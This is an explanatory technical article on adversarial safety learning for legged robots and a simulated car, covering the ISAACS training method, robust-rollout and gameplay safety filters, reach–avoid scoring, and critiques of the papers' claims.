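# Jaime Fernández Fisac's adversarial safety learning for robots: ISAACS and gameplay filters

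## Robot safety as a game against the worst disturbance

A safety filter is a program that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes and overrides any that would later lead to a fall or collision. Jaime Fernández Fisac's group at Princeton University designs filters to withstand the worst push, gust of wind or modelling error within a stated bound, and trains a simulated opponent to search for that worst case.

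Most of this work appears in two papers. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023), presented at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, describes the training method and tests it on a simulated race car. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses the method to keep two real four-legged robots from falling. It has two co-authors from Google DeepMind and was presented at the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning, whose proceedings came out in 2025. Kai-Chieh Hsu and Duy Phuong Nguyen are joint first authors of both papers.

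A general-purpose robot keeps getting new jobs. Each job comes with its own task policy, the controller that pursues the job without regard to safety, and proving every new task policy safe is slow. A filter that depends only on the conditions the robot will meet, and not on the job, has to be built only once. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, showed that in principle this separation does not have to reduce performance. A perfect filter overrides only the actions that could put the robot in a state from which no controller could keep it safe. With that filter, a task policy designed without considering safety can still do as well as any safe controller. But nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest.

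### Failure set and safe set

The state $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment, such as positions, speeds and joint angles. The control $u$ is what the robot does, within the limits of its motors. The disturbance $d$ is everything the designer cannot predict, such as a shove, a worn motor or an error in the simulator, and it may take any value inside a bounded set $D$. Together, $x$, $u$ and $d$ determine the next state, $f(x,u,d)$. Because $d$ includes modelling error, the model can be inaccurate as long as its error stays within the bound.

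The failure set $F$ holds the states the robot must never enter. The safe set is smaller than everything outside $F$: a drone that flies towards a wall too fast to turn has not crashed yet, but no controller can save it. In symbols, the safe set is

$$\Omega=\{x : \exists\,\pi^u\ \forall\,\pi^d\ \forall t,\ x(t)\notin F\},$$

the states from which there exists a control policy $\pi^u$ such that, for every disturbance policy $\pi^d$, the robot stays out of failure at all times.

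The order of "there exists" and "for every" matters a lot. Suppose a robot may be shoved from the left or the right, and it can survive one shove by bracing left and the other by bracing right. With the order swapped, this robot would count as safe because some brace works for each shove, even though it would have to know which shove was coming. The definition requires one policy that survives both. That policy can still react to what happens, since it is a rule from states to actions, but it must be the same rule for every opponent.

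Every filter of this kind has a fallback policy, a safety controller that takes over when the filter overrides an action. The filter allows an action if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards. If the next action fails this check, the fallback takes over, and it can keep the robot safe from there because the previous action passed the same check. The fallback may never need to run. Some filters make the check by looking up a precomputed value for the robot's state, while others simulate the near future, which engineers call a rollout.

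### From a yes/no game to a number

Whether the robot fails is a yes/no question, which makes it awkward to optimise. Rufus Isaacs, who founded the theory of such pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, showed how to turn any game with a plain winner (a "game of kind") into one with a continuous score (a "game of degree"). For example, a pursuer trying to catch an evader can instead try to minimise the closest distance between them.

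For a robot the score is a safety margin $g(x)$, a number that is negative exactly when $x$ is in the failure set. The distance to the nearest obstacle will do, counted as negative on contact. The score for a whole run is the lowest margin the robot ever reaches. The robot tries to make this as high as possible and the disturbance tries to make it as low as possible. Write $V(x)$ for the result when both play perfectly from state $x$. Then $V(x)\ge 0$ exactly when $x$ is in the safe set, and $V$ satisfies the Isaacs equation, in which $x'=f(x,u,d)$ stands for the next state:

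$$V(x)=\max_u\ \min_d\ \min\{\,g(x),\ V(x')\,\}.$$

In words, the highest minimum margin the robot can secure is the smaller of its current margin and the highest minimum margin it can secure from the next state. At each step, the robot picks its control first so that the opponent can see it before choosing the most damaging disturbance.

As an example of the equation, suppose the robot's current margin is 0.3, and it has two controls and faces two possible disturbances. Each entry is the value of $V$ at the next state.

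| Control | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The inner minimum is −0.1 for A and 0.1 for B, so the outer maximum picks B. This gives $V(x)=\min\{0.3,\ 0.1\}=0.1$, so the state is safe. If A were the only control available, the value would be −0.1 and the robot would be outside the safe set, even though its margin is still 0.3.

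The filter follows almost directly, but the group has published it in two forms that are easy to confuse. In the ISAACS paper, Hsu and colleagues let the task policy act as long as $V(x)\ge\epsilon$ at the current state, with $\epsilon$ zero or slightly above, and otherwise switch to the optimal safety policy. In the review by Hsu and colleagues, the filter instead checks the value of the state that the proposed action would lead to under the worst disturbance. Suppose the current state has value 0.1 and the task policy proposes A, which would lead to a state with value −0.1. The filter that checks the next state switches to B, while the one that checks the current state allows A unless $\epsilon$ is above 0.1. So $\epsilon$ has to be at least as large as the amount by which one bad action can lower the value. On a robot that updates its control many times a second, this drop is usually small,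 so a small $\epsilon$ is enough.

Either form switches on and off abruptly, so the robot can jerk when a task policy repeatedly drives it to the boundary of the safe set. Control barrier functions, a popular alternative, correct the action smoothly, but they usually protect a smaller safe set, and there is no general method for constructing them.

### Average case and worst case

The table also shows the difference between two ways of training a robot in simulation. Domain randomisation draws the conditions at random for each training run, and the controller learns to do well on average. A, the control that can fail, has the better average margin unless the harmful disturbance turns up in more than two thirds of the runs. In adversarial training, a second learner chooses the disturbance to hurt the controller, which favours B.

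With only two disturbances, a trainer that counted failures instead of averaging margins would also choose B, which never fails, because random draws would soon include both. Counting failures helps much less when the disturbance has many components, because random draws then rarely produce the damaging combination. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the chance of drawing the worst case falls exponentially with the number of components. If a harmful push needs each of six numbers to land in a particular tenth of its range, a uniform draw has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, and a fall may take several such pushes in a row. An opponent that learns can gradually learn to find these pushes. Domain randomisation has still produced agile walking robots, but their robustness is hard to quantify.

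### Why exact solutions stop at about six variables

For small systems, engineers can solve the Isaacs equation numerically with a family of methods called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The program lays a grid over all possible states, sets $V$ equal to $g$ everywhere, and works backwards in time, applying the equation at every grid point until the values converge. The solution is accurate up to the resolution of the grid and also gives the best safety policy.

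The grid quickly becomes too large because its size multiplies with every added variable. For a simulated car with five state variables, Hsu and colleagues needed about 91 million values and 0.7 gigabytes, or roughly 39 points per variable. A sixth variable at that resolution would take 27 gigabytes. The four-legged robots have 36 state variables, 18 for position and posture and 18 for how fast these change, and the same grid would need more than $10^{57}$ values. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at five variables, and the review by Hsu and colleagues puts it at six, but legged robots need 30 to 50. Earlier filters for walking robots avoided the problem by using simplified models, which hold only near a steady gait and fail once a hard shove pushes the robot out of it.

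Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, took another way out. They gave up the grid and had reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, approximate the value from simulated experience. This needed a change to the equation. Consider a robot standing still with a margin of 0.5, so that the next state is the same as the current one. The equation reads $V=\min\{0.5,\ V\}$, and any number up to 0.5 solves it. A learner that starts from a wrong guess of −3 has no reason to move. The 2019 version adds a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

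$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\,\min\{\,g(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\,\}.$$

Now 0.5 is the only solution for the standing robot, and repeated updates move any starting guess towards it. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the same idea to humanoid robots, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues for another step.

Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. In the earlier example, the state has a margin of 0.3, but the robot cannot avoid ending up at −0.1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the equation gives −0.06, which is correctly negative. With $\gamma=0.7$, it gives 0.02, which wrongly classifies the state as safe. The value recovers its original meaning only as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted formulations for changing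 what reachability means and proposes a repair.

The 2019 method reached systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the grid's limit. But its equation omits the disturbance $d$ and assumes the robot's model is exact. It also estimates $V$ with a neural network, whose estimate can be wrong at any state, so a filter that relies on it can't guarantee safety. ISAACS reintroduced the disturbance as an opponent and was designed to recover the guarantee as well.

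### How much to demand

All of this protects the robot only against disturbances inside $D$. That bound is part of the robot's operational design domain (ODD), a term from self-driving cars for the stated conditions under which a system must work safely. Nguyen and colleagues describe the ODD as a social contract between a robot's operator and the public, and they base much of their case for worst-case safety on this idea. They argue that robots that could hurt people should meet the same standard as elevators and bridges. We certify elevators for all loads up to 300 kg, not 95% of them, and bridges for all earthquakes up to magnitude 8, not 99% of them, and we treat any failure within those limits as a broken promise.

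The alternative is probabilistic safety, which requires only that the probability of failure stay below a small threshold. A robot that meets this standard may fail even when every assumption holds, whereas a failure under a worst-case guarantee means that an assumption was false, so investigators can look for the false one. In their review, Hsu and colleagues accept the probabilistic standard for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for driving, where dangerous events are often rare.

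The comparison with elevators seems right about what the public expects, but less helpful about how to meet that expectation. An elevator that holds 300 kg will also hold 200 kg, so one test at the limit covers lighter loads too. A single test at the limit isn't enough for a walking robot, because the push that topples it may be a moderate one that arrives while a leg is in the air. Testers therefore have to search for the pushes that make it fall.

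Nguyen and colleagues argue that "worst case" means the worst case within the robot's operational design domain (ODD), not the worst conceivable one. They are answering a common objection that planning for the worst makes robots useless. Early self-driving prototypes, for example, sometimes gave up on merging into busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead. On the authors' view, a robot is too cautious only if it guards against events its owners do not care about, in which case the owners should take those events out of the ODD.

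This logic is hard to fault, but it makes the choice of bound the difficult part. Lowering the maximum force is easy, but ruling out implausible sequences is harder, because a bound on the disturbance at each moment still allows a gust that reverses direction at every time step, and a perfect opponent will use that gust if it hurts the robot. Human behaviour is even harder to bound. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) concede in *Human-AI Safety* that without good models of human behaviour, the safest ODD has traditionally been rigidly pessimistic, which often makes machines overcautious. The bound must also allow for errors in the robot's estimate of its own state, which the theory otherwise assumes is accurate.

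Nguyen and colleagues leave it to designers and regulators to decide which conditions a robot must withstand. For their own robots, they chose pushes of up to 50 newtons on the torso, on flat ground. The theoretical guarantee does not cover a 60-newton shove or a sloping floor, though the robot may still cope.

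## ISAACS: training a safety controller against an adversary

ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety) trains the fallback policy in simulation against an adversary that picks the disturbances and learns at the same time. The safety filter built on the trained policy comes with a proof of safety over a limited time that holds even if training went badly.

Hsu and colleagues tried the method on their simulated car with five state variables. They chose this car because they could compute its true safe set and check each learned part against it. They did not intend the test to show that ISAACS scales to complex robots.

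The car is 0.5 m long and 0.2 m wide, and drives along a straight road 1.2 m wide with five car-sized obstacles. Its state consists of two position coordinates, speed, heading and steering angle. The controller sets the acceleration and how fast the steering angle changes. The disturbance has five components, one added to the rate of change of each state variable. In the filter tests, each component could be as large as 0.1, so the disturbance could push the car sideways at up to 0.1 m/s. The car fails if it leaves the road, touches an obstacle or turns more than 90 degrees from the road's direction.

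### The training loop

ISAACS trains three neural networks. Two are policies that take in the robot's state. The fallback policy outputs a control, and the adversary outputs a disturbance. During training, each policy outputs a probability distribution, and the program draws an action from it. The third network, the critic $Q(x,u,d)$, predicts how close the robot will come to failure if it applies control $u$ in state $x$ under disturbance $d$ and both policies choose the actions after that.

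The updates follow soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which a critic scores actions and a policy shifts towards high-scoring ones. ISAACS adds a second policy, the adversary, which shifts towards low-scoring actions. Hsu and colleagues first trained the fallback policy without disturbances, then trained the adversary to attack that fixed policy, and finally trained both together.

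Each simulated game lasts up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds of driving. At every step, the program saves the state, the control, the disturbance, the next state $x'$ and its safety margin $g'=g(x')$ in a replay buffer, a large store of past experience. It then draws random batches from the buffer to update the networks.

For each stored step, the program computes a target value

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,g'+\gamma\,\min\{\,g',\ Q(x',u',d')\,\}$$

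and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between $Q(x,u,d)$ and $y$. This is the discounted safety equation with the disturbance put back in. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the margin at the next state is 0.4, and the critic's value there is −0.2 because an obstacle is too close to avoid. The target is $0.04-0.18=-0.14$. If the critic had predicted 0.1 for the current state, the update lowers that prediction. Over many updates, negative values spread backwards from crashes to the states that lead to them. The $Q$ inside the target comes from a copy of the critic that changes slowly, so that the target does not jump with every update.

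The target contains no maximum over controls and no minimum over disturbances, although the Isaacs equation has both. The program simply draws $u'$ and $d'$ from the current policies, so the critic scores these two players and not perfect ones. The maximum and minimum come in through the policy updates, which reduce the losses

$$L_u=\mathbb{E}\big[-Q(x,\tilde u,d)+\alpha_u\log\pi^u(\tilde u\mid x)\big],$$

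$$L_d=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(x,u,\tilde d)+\alpha_d\log\pi^d(\tilde d\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\tilde u$ and $\tilde d$ are newly sampled from the two policies, and the other values come from the buffer. The fallback policy reduces its loss by choosing controls with a high $Q$, and the adversary by choosing disturbances with a low $Q$. The logarithms provide an entropy bonus, which lowers a policy's loss when it spreads its probability over many actions and so keeps it exploring. The weights $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_d$ shrink during training.

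### A faster adversary and a leaderboard

The program updates the critic and the adversary several times for each update of the fallback policy. In the Isaacs equation, the disturbance has the advantage of moving second, after the control is chosen. The adversary network lacks this advantage because it sees only the state and not the control. But between updates of the fallback policy, the adversary trains against a fixed policy and can learn which control that policy tends to apply in each state, which gives it much of the same advantage.

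Two players that train only against each other's latest version can cycle through the same strategies. For example, the adversary might shove a robot from the left until the fallback policy learns to brace left. When the adversary switches to the right, the fallback policy learns to brace right but forgets how to brace left, so the adversary switches back. The robot never learns to survive both shoves, even though each player keeps learning to beat its latest opponent.

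To prevent this, ISAACS keeps a leaderboard of past fallback policies and past adversaries. At the end of each training round, the current versions join the board and play several games against the saved opponents. The program ranks every policy by its win rate against all opponents on the board and drops the worst one when the board is full. At the start of each training game, it draws an adversary from the board, favouring those with high win rates. The preference is mild, since the paper's softmax formula would pick an adversary that wins 80% of its games over one that wins 20% only about 65% of the time. The disturbances these old adversaries choose go into the replay buffer used to update the fallback policy, so the policy keeps practising against attacks that the latest adversary no longer makes.

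None of this guarantees that training converges. *MAGICS* (2024), a later training method, comes with a proof of local convergence.

### Why the filter does not trust the adversary

The simplest filter based on the trained policies would simulate a game between them at every step and allow the proposed action if the fallback policy then survived against the adversary. Hsu and colleagues tested this filter, which they call a direct rollout, but did not rely on it because flaws in the two policies have very different consequences.

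A weak fallback policy will crash in some simulated games that a better policy would have survived. The filter then overrides a safe action, and the robot loses some time. If the adversary is weak, the filter may allow an action that can lead to a crash, because the fallback policy will survive some games that it would have lost to a stronger opponent.

The difference comes from the "there exists" and "for every" in the definition of the safe set. One example is enough to show that a safe control policy exists, even if the example comes from an untrusted network. But surviving one adversary, however well trained, doesn't guarantee surviving the others. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep the learned fallback policy as an "untrusted oracle" that suggests actions, and replace the learned adversary with a calculation that covers every disturbance in $D$.

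### The robust-rollout filter

At each control step, the filter simulates one step with the task policy's action, then $H$ steps with the fallback policy, all with zero disturbance. This gives a planned path, with a state $\bar x_\tau$ and a control $\bar u_\tau$ for each future step $\tau$.

The car will not follow this path exactly, because disturbances will push it off. If nothing corrected the drift, a sideways push of 0.1 m/s would move the car 0.5 m over a 50-step plan, which lasts 5 seconds. A car in the middle of the road has only 0.5 m free on either side, so the filter would reject practically everything. The fallback network cannot be relied on to correct the drift either, since nothing guarantees that it steers back to the path. So the filter computes a tracking controller around the path, using a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator:

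$$u=\bar u_\tau+K_\tau\,(x-\bar x_\tau).$$

The matrix $K_\tau$ turns any deviation from the path into a correction of the control.

Next the filter works out how far the car could stray despite these corrections. Let $R_\tau$ be the set of all deviations that some allowed sequence of disturbances could produce by step $\tau$. The filter computes each set from the previous one:

$$R_{\tau+1}=A_\tau R_\tau\ \oplus\ B_\tau D\ \oplus\ E_\tau.$$

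The term $A_\tau R_\tau$ is what remains of the earlier deviations after the tracking controller has acted on them. $B_\tau D$ is everything a new disturbance can add. $E_\tau$ is a box that contains the linearisation error, which comes from treating the car's nonlinear dynamics as linear near the path. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other.

Sideways drift alone gives a rough idea of how much tracking helps. The disturbance can add 0.01 m in each 0.1-second step. If the tracking controller removed a fifth of the deviation at every step, the total could never exceed 0.05 m, a tenth of the uncorrected drift. The real calculation has five dimensions and uses zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat sides that a computer can add together with little computation.

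The filter allows the task policy's action if two conditions hold at every step of the plan. The planned state plus every deviation in $R_\tau$, enlarged by the car's footprint, must stay clear of the failure set, and the tracking controller must not need more acceleration or steering than the car has. The car then carries out the action and the filter saves the plan. If the action fails the check, the car follows the tracking controller from the last plan that passed. If that plan runs out before a new one passes, the car uses the raw network, which has no guarantee.

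### What the theorem guarantees

By the theorem, if the check succeeds at the starting state when the fallback policy chooses the first action, the filter keeps the robot out of the failure set for at least $H+1$ steps under any disturbances in $D$.

The proof starts from the successful check, which has produced a plan whose sets for steps 1 to $H+1$ all avoid failure. After the first action, the robot is in the set for step 1, because that set contains the result of every allowed disturbance. If every later check fails, the robot follows the tracking controller, and by the same reasoning it is in the set for each step from 2 to $H+1$. If a later check succeeds, it produces a new plan, and the count of $H+1$ steps starts again.

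The theorem holds regardless of the fallback network's quality, but a badly trained network would fail the check more often, and the robot would get little done.

For the car, with $H=50$, the guarantee lasts 5.1 seconds and renews with every successful check. But nothing ensures that another check will succeed, because a plan can avoid every obstacle for 5.1 seconds and still end with the car heading for one it can no longer avoid.

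A guarantee with no time limit needs a target set, a region outside the failure set where some simple controller can keep the robot indefinitely under any allowed disturbance. The filter must also require that the plan bring the robot into the target set within $H+1$ steps, for every possible deviation from the plan, so that the simple controller can take over. Hsu and colleagues describe this extension in a remark, but the check they define and test on the car doesn't include it. A target set can be hard to find. Even parking the car wouldn't provide one here, because the disturbance could slide it sideways off the road.

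### How good the learned parts were

The networks have 69,634 parameters, less than a thousandth of the number of values in the grid. Hsu and colleagues ran the learned policies starting from each of the grid's 91 million cells and compared the outcomes with the true ones.

The critic mostly erred on the side of caution. Its false-safe rate (unsafe states labelled safe) was 1.4%, and its false-unsafe rate (safe states labelled unsafe) was 20.4%. Some of this caution may have been justified, since the critic learns to predict how the learned fallback policy will do. Against the worst-case disturbance from the grid solution, that policy failed starting from 10.4% of the truly safe states.

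The learned adversary did worse. A direct rollout against it wrongly predicted safety in 12% of the states where the fallback policy fails in the true worst case. This is the main evidence for checking all disturbances instead. The paper gives all these rates next to plots of a single slice of the state space, with the car moving straight down the road at 1 m/s, and it is unclear whether the rates describe that slice or the whole grid.

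The fallback policy still worked well as a controller. In 400 runs from random starting states, Hsu and colleagues raised the disturbance bound step by step. Policies trained with no disturbance or with domain randomisation got worse quickly, while the ISAACS policy trained against the strongest adversary stayed close to the grid's optimal policy.

### Comparing the filters

In the filter tests, the task policy was a trajectory optimiser with a penalty for coming too close to failure, but the penalty was not enough to keep the car safe. The worst-case disturbance from the grid solution acted on the car throughout. Hsu and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds.

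| Filter | Allows an action if | Runs without failure | Proof of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust rollout, 50 steps | the fallback plan avoids failure under every allowed disturbance | 100% | yes, for 51 steps |
| Direct rollout | the fallback policy survives the learned adversary | 99% | no |
| Critic, threshold 0 | the predicted value is at least 0 | 94% | no |
| Critic, threshold 0.05 | the predicted value is at least 0.05 | 100% | no |

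With 395 starting states, 99% means about four failures and 94% means about 24. The robust-rollout filter reached 100% only when the plan was long enough. This is consistent with the weakness of a time-limited guarantee, because a shorter plan is more likely to end in a position where failure is unavoidable.

The critic with a threshold of 0.05 did as well as the robust rollout, so this test alone gives no reason to prefer the rollout. But the designer has to tune the critic's threshold, and in this experiment they could test it against the true worst-case disturbance. For a robot too complex for the grid method, that disturbance is unknown, and a threshold that looks safe in testing may be too low.

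The direct rollout failed in only 1% of runs even though the learned adversary missed 12% of the dangerous states, probably because the filter repeats its check every 0.1 seconds. A car heading into danger passes through many states, and the filter only has to detect the problem in one of them while the fallback policy can still get the car out.

The robust-rollout filter's perfect score depends on how Hsu and colleagues chose the 395 starting states. From each one, the task policy would fail on its own, but the learned fallback policy could survive the worst-case disturbance. This is a fair way to test whether a filter intervenes in time, since no filter can help if its fallback policy is bound to fail. But it excludes truly safe states from which the learned policy crashes, so the 100% is not the safety rate for a car starting from an arbitrary state in the safe set.

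The other choice concerns the linearisation error, which the proof needs a box $E_\tau$ to be certain to contain. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues instead widened the disturbance bound by 5% in every dimension when computing the sets. They do not show that 5% is always enough, so the theorem does not strictly cover the filter they ran. The absence of failures suggests that the margin was sufficient for this car. The dynamics of a robot whose feet hit the ground and slip would be much harder to linearise.

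### The price in extra overrides

Hsu and colleagues call the robust-rollout filter's added caution "moderate" and report that the filter intervened about as often as the critic with the tuned threshold. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues, with the same two first authors, were more critical. They wrote that the robust-rollout filter had overridden the task policy five times as often as the filter based on the grid solution, and gave this as a reason to design a new filter.

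The grid-based filter also protects against every allowed disturbance, so worst-case safety alone cannot explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from how the robust rollout plans. The optimal policy can react to a push by going around the other side of an obstacle, whereas the robust rollout must verify that one tracking controller can keep the car near one path chosen in advance. The sets it computes also allow for deviations that may never occur together. More recently, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, including Fisac, dropped the separate filter and trained a single policy for both the task and safety in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

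The direct rollout came close to the grid-based filter in safety and in how rarely it intervened. It also needs only one simulated run per check, with no sets or linearisation. Hsu and colleagues previewed tests on a four-legged robot in their poster when they presented ISAACS at the 2023 conference. They had paired the learned fallback policy with a critic filter for those tests, but for the finished version they used the direct rollout, which became the gameplay filter.

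## How the gameplay filter decides when to override

The gameplay filter simulates one match between the fallback policy and the learned adversary, and lets the task policy act only if the fallback wins. Hsu and colleagues had tried this direct rollout on the car but declined to rely on it. They wrote on their ISAACS poster that such filters "can fail, but rarely do".

They switched to simulating a single match for the walking robots because checking every disturbance is impractical with 36 state variables. Even with only two possible pushes at each step, a 300-step match would allow $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, different attacks. The robust-rollout filter avoids listing them by enclosing their effects in sets, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that these sets must be tight, or the filter overrides too much, and quick to compute, or the answer comes too late. A single match needs only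 a physics simulator that returns the next state for a given state, control and push.

In exchange, the filter loses its proof and depends heavily on the adversary. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained the adversary further after the joint training, against the finished fallback policy it would face in the filter. In some training runs, the adversary always pushed from the same side, which left the fallback policy vulnerable to pushes from the other. The researchers fixed this by mirroring the sideways forces in recorded games and simulating the games again. A left–right bias is easy to notice, but an adversary for a 36-variable robot could have other gaps that nobody would think to look for.

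### One decision, step by step

Each simulated step lasts 0.01 seconds, and a match runs for at most 300 steps. Because the answer takes time to arrive, the filter judges what the robot will do after the delay:

1. For the first 10 steps, the simulated robot follows whichever policy the filter chose last time, since the real robot will be doing the same while it waits.
2. For the next 10 steps, it follows the task policy.
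3. From then on, it follows the fallback policy.

The adversary pushes the simulated robot throughout. If the simulated robot reaches the target set during the third stage without having failed, the filter lets the task policy control the real robot for the next 10 steps. If it fails first or the 300 steps run out, the filter switches to the fallback.

The robot fails if a corner of the box around its torso comes within 10 cm of the ground, or a knee within 5 cm. The target set is a low, nearly motionless stance on four legs. The torso may move no faster than 0.2 m/s and turn no faster than 10 degrees per second along each axis, its corners may be no higher than 40 cm, and every foot must be within 5 cm of the ground. Inside this set, the fallback is a simple controller that holds the leg joints in a fixed pose; elsewhere, it is the learned network, which steers the robot toward the stance.

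A walking robot is usually outside the target set because it moves too fast or lifts a foot too high. So the filter effectively checks whether the robot could walk for another tenth of a second and still settle into the low stance within three seconds, while the adversary keeps pushing it.

When a check fails, the gameplay filter switches to the fallback without checking that the fallback would win from the current state. Like the robust-rollout filter, it relies on the last successful check. But the gameplay filter's check covers only one attack, so the real pushes may take the robot to a state that no earlier match reached.

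### Scoring a match

The reach–avoid outcome turns each match into a number. It uses the safety margin $g$, which is negative when the robot has failed, and a target margin $\ell$, which is negative when the robot is outside the target set:

$$J=\max_{\tau}\ \min\Big\{\,\ell(x_\tau),\ \min_{s\le\tau} g(x_s)\Big\}.$$

For each time $\tau$, the formula takes the smaller of the target margin at that time and the lowest safety margin up to then. The outcome is the largest of these values over the match. It is positive only if the robot reaches the target set without failing first.

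| Step | $g$ | Lowest $g$ so far | $\ell$ | Smaller of $\ell$ and lowest $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The highest number in the last column is 0.05, so the robot wins. If $g$ instead dipped to −0.02 at the third step, the lowest margin would stay there from then on. The outcome would be −0.02, and the robot would lose even though it reaches the target set one step later.

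The filter needs only the sign of the outcome, so it can stop the simulation as soon as the robot falls, or once it enters the target set under the fallback's control. The outcome's magnitude means little because $\ell$ is the smallest of several margins in different units, such as metres and degrees per second.

Training uses the same idea. The loop is that of ISAACS, but the critic now learns to solve the equation

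$$V(x)=\max_u\ \min_d\ \min\big\{\,g(x),\ \max\{\ell(x),\ V(x')\}\big\}.$$

To win from a state, the robot must not have failed and must either already be in the target set or be able to win from the next state.

### What a short lookahead does

If the simulation in the table stops after three steps, the reach–avoid outcome is −0.1 and the filter overrides the task policy. An avoid-only filter, which checks only that the robot has not failed, would approve because the lowest margin is 0.1. That approval happens to be correct here, but an avoid-only filter that looks two steps ahead would also approve in the version where the robot fails at the third step.

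When the horizon is too short, the reach–avoid filter rejects some safe actions because the robot runs out of time to reach the target set, and the avoid-only filter approves some unsafe ones because the match ends before the robot falls. A longer match reduces both errors. Nguyen and colleagues prefer reach–avoid because designers rarely know in advance how long a horizon they need, and a filter that is too cautious is better than one that is not cautious enough. With a long enough horizon, the extra caution should mostly disappear, because a robot that can stay safe at all can usually come to a stable stance.

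In simulation, the reach–avoid filter kept the robot safe in 100% of runs at every horizon tested, including 10 steps, and overrode the task policy less often as the horizon grew. At 10 steps, the avoid-only filter had more failures than the unfiltered task policy.

The 100% at 10 steps is less impressive than it seems, because the filter must have rejected most of what the task policy proposed. A robot can seldom settle into a stance in a tenth of a second. The version with the 10-step delay could not use such a short horizon, since its fallback takes over only after step 20. Nguyen and colleagues do not name the disturbance that acted on the robot in this study. It was probably mild, because the same filter let the robot fall in some of their other simulations, even under random pushes. The study supports the claim about which way each filter errs, but it doesn't show that the reach–avoid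 filter is safe against the worst allowed push.

### Reaching the target set and staying there

A match ends when the robot enters the target set, so the simulation doesn't cover what happens next. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed how this can go wrong, using a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, that had to jump across a 25 cm gap under pushes of up to 30 newtons. The target set included every state in which the robot was on the far side, upright, close to the ground and not moving too fast.

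A filter trained on the plain reach–avoid objective got the robot across in 87.4% of 1,000 episodes, but the robot crossed, landed safely and stayed safe in only 63.3%. The filter sometimes got the robot to the far side in a state from which it then fell, because it had learned only to reach that side. An avoid-only filter kept the robot safe in 85.6% of episodes, but the robot crossed in just 0.8%, because the filter's objective did not reward jumping.

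They solve this by training in two stages. The first finds the part of the target set where the robot can stay indefinitely. It treats leaving the target set as a failure by using the smaller of $g$ and $\ell$ as the safety margin. The second stage trains the robot to reach that smaller set and also treats entering the rest of the original target set as a failure. With the new filter, the robot crossed in 89.7% of episodes and succeeded in 86.9%. Episodes in which it crossed but did not stay safe fell from 241 to 28. A real Go2 also made the jump with this filter.

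In theory, this problem should not affect the gameplay filter. Chenevert, Li and colleagues explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024) that a reach–avoid policy is forced out of the target set only if the robot cannot stay in some part of that set. Their example is a vehicle that arrives too fast to stop. Nguyen and colleagues chose a target set in which the stance controller was supposed to hold the robot against any allowed push, so the first training stage would have nothing to remove.

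But they chose this set by trial, not by proof, and a small change in motion can take the robot out of it. A robot that enters at 0.19 m/s with a foot 4 cm in the air counts as having won. If a 50-newton push then makes the torso sway at 0.21 m/s, the robot has left the target set. It hasn't fallen, and the learned fallback may well bring it back, but the argument for indefinite safety depends on the stance controller keeping it in the set. Running each match slightly past the moment of entry would take little extra computation and could reveal cases where the robot doesn't stay there.

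The gameplay filter should not copy the stricter rule from *Winning a Won Game* that the robot must never leave the target set after entering it. That rule suits the gap jumper, which is done once it lands. The walking robots start in their target set, the low stance, and have to leave it to walk, so they only need to be able to return to it.

### Does a simulated fall prove the danger is real?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a rollout has an important advantage over a critic. If the simulated robot falls, they say, this is a "valid certificate" that some allowed disturbance will make the real robot fail unless the filter intervenes immediately. This holds even if the adversary is weak, because one successful attack is enough. The filter therefore never raises a false alarm, a guarantee that a critic's neural network estimate doesn't provide.

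This claim is too strong. A simulated fall shows that the robot falls under one allowed attack when it runs the task policy for a tenth of a second and then switches to this fallback. A better fallback might have survived the same attack, in which case the robot was still in the safe set. The task policy might also have survived if the filter had left it in control. For example, a walking controller may be about to put a foot down when the fallback interrupts the step and trips. The match doesn't show whether the task policy would have recovered, because the fallback replaces it after 10 steps.

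The fall also happened in a simulation that started from an estimate of the robot's state. If sensor errors make the robot appear to be tipping over, the simulated robot may fall while the real one is fine. Nguyen and colleagues define the operational design domain as the simulator plus pushes of up to 50 newtons, so a simulated fall counts as possible under that definition. Whether it could happen on a real floor depends on the simulator's accuracy.

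The certificate doesn't cover matches that run out of time either, where the robot did not fall and might have reached the stance a moment later. Nguyen and colleagues say that the filter logs the future it prevents at each override, so the owner only has to decide whether the robot should have avoided "that hypothetical crash". After a timeout, the log contains no crash, so an owner would need to count these cases separately to judge how often the filter intervenes for a good reason.

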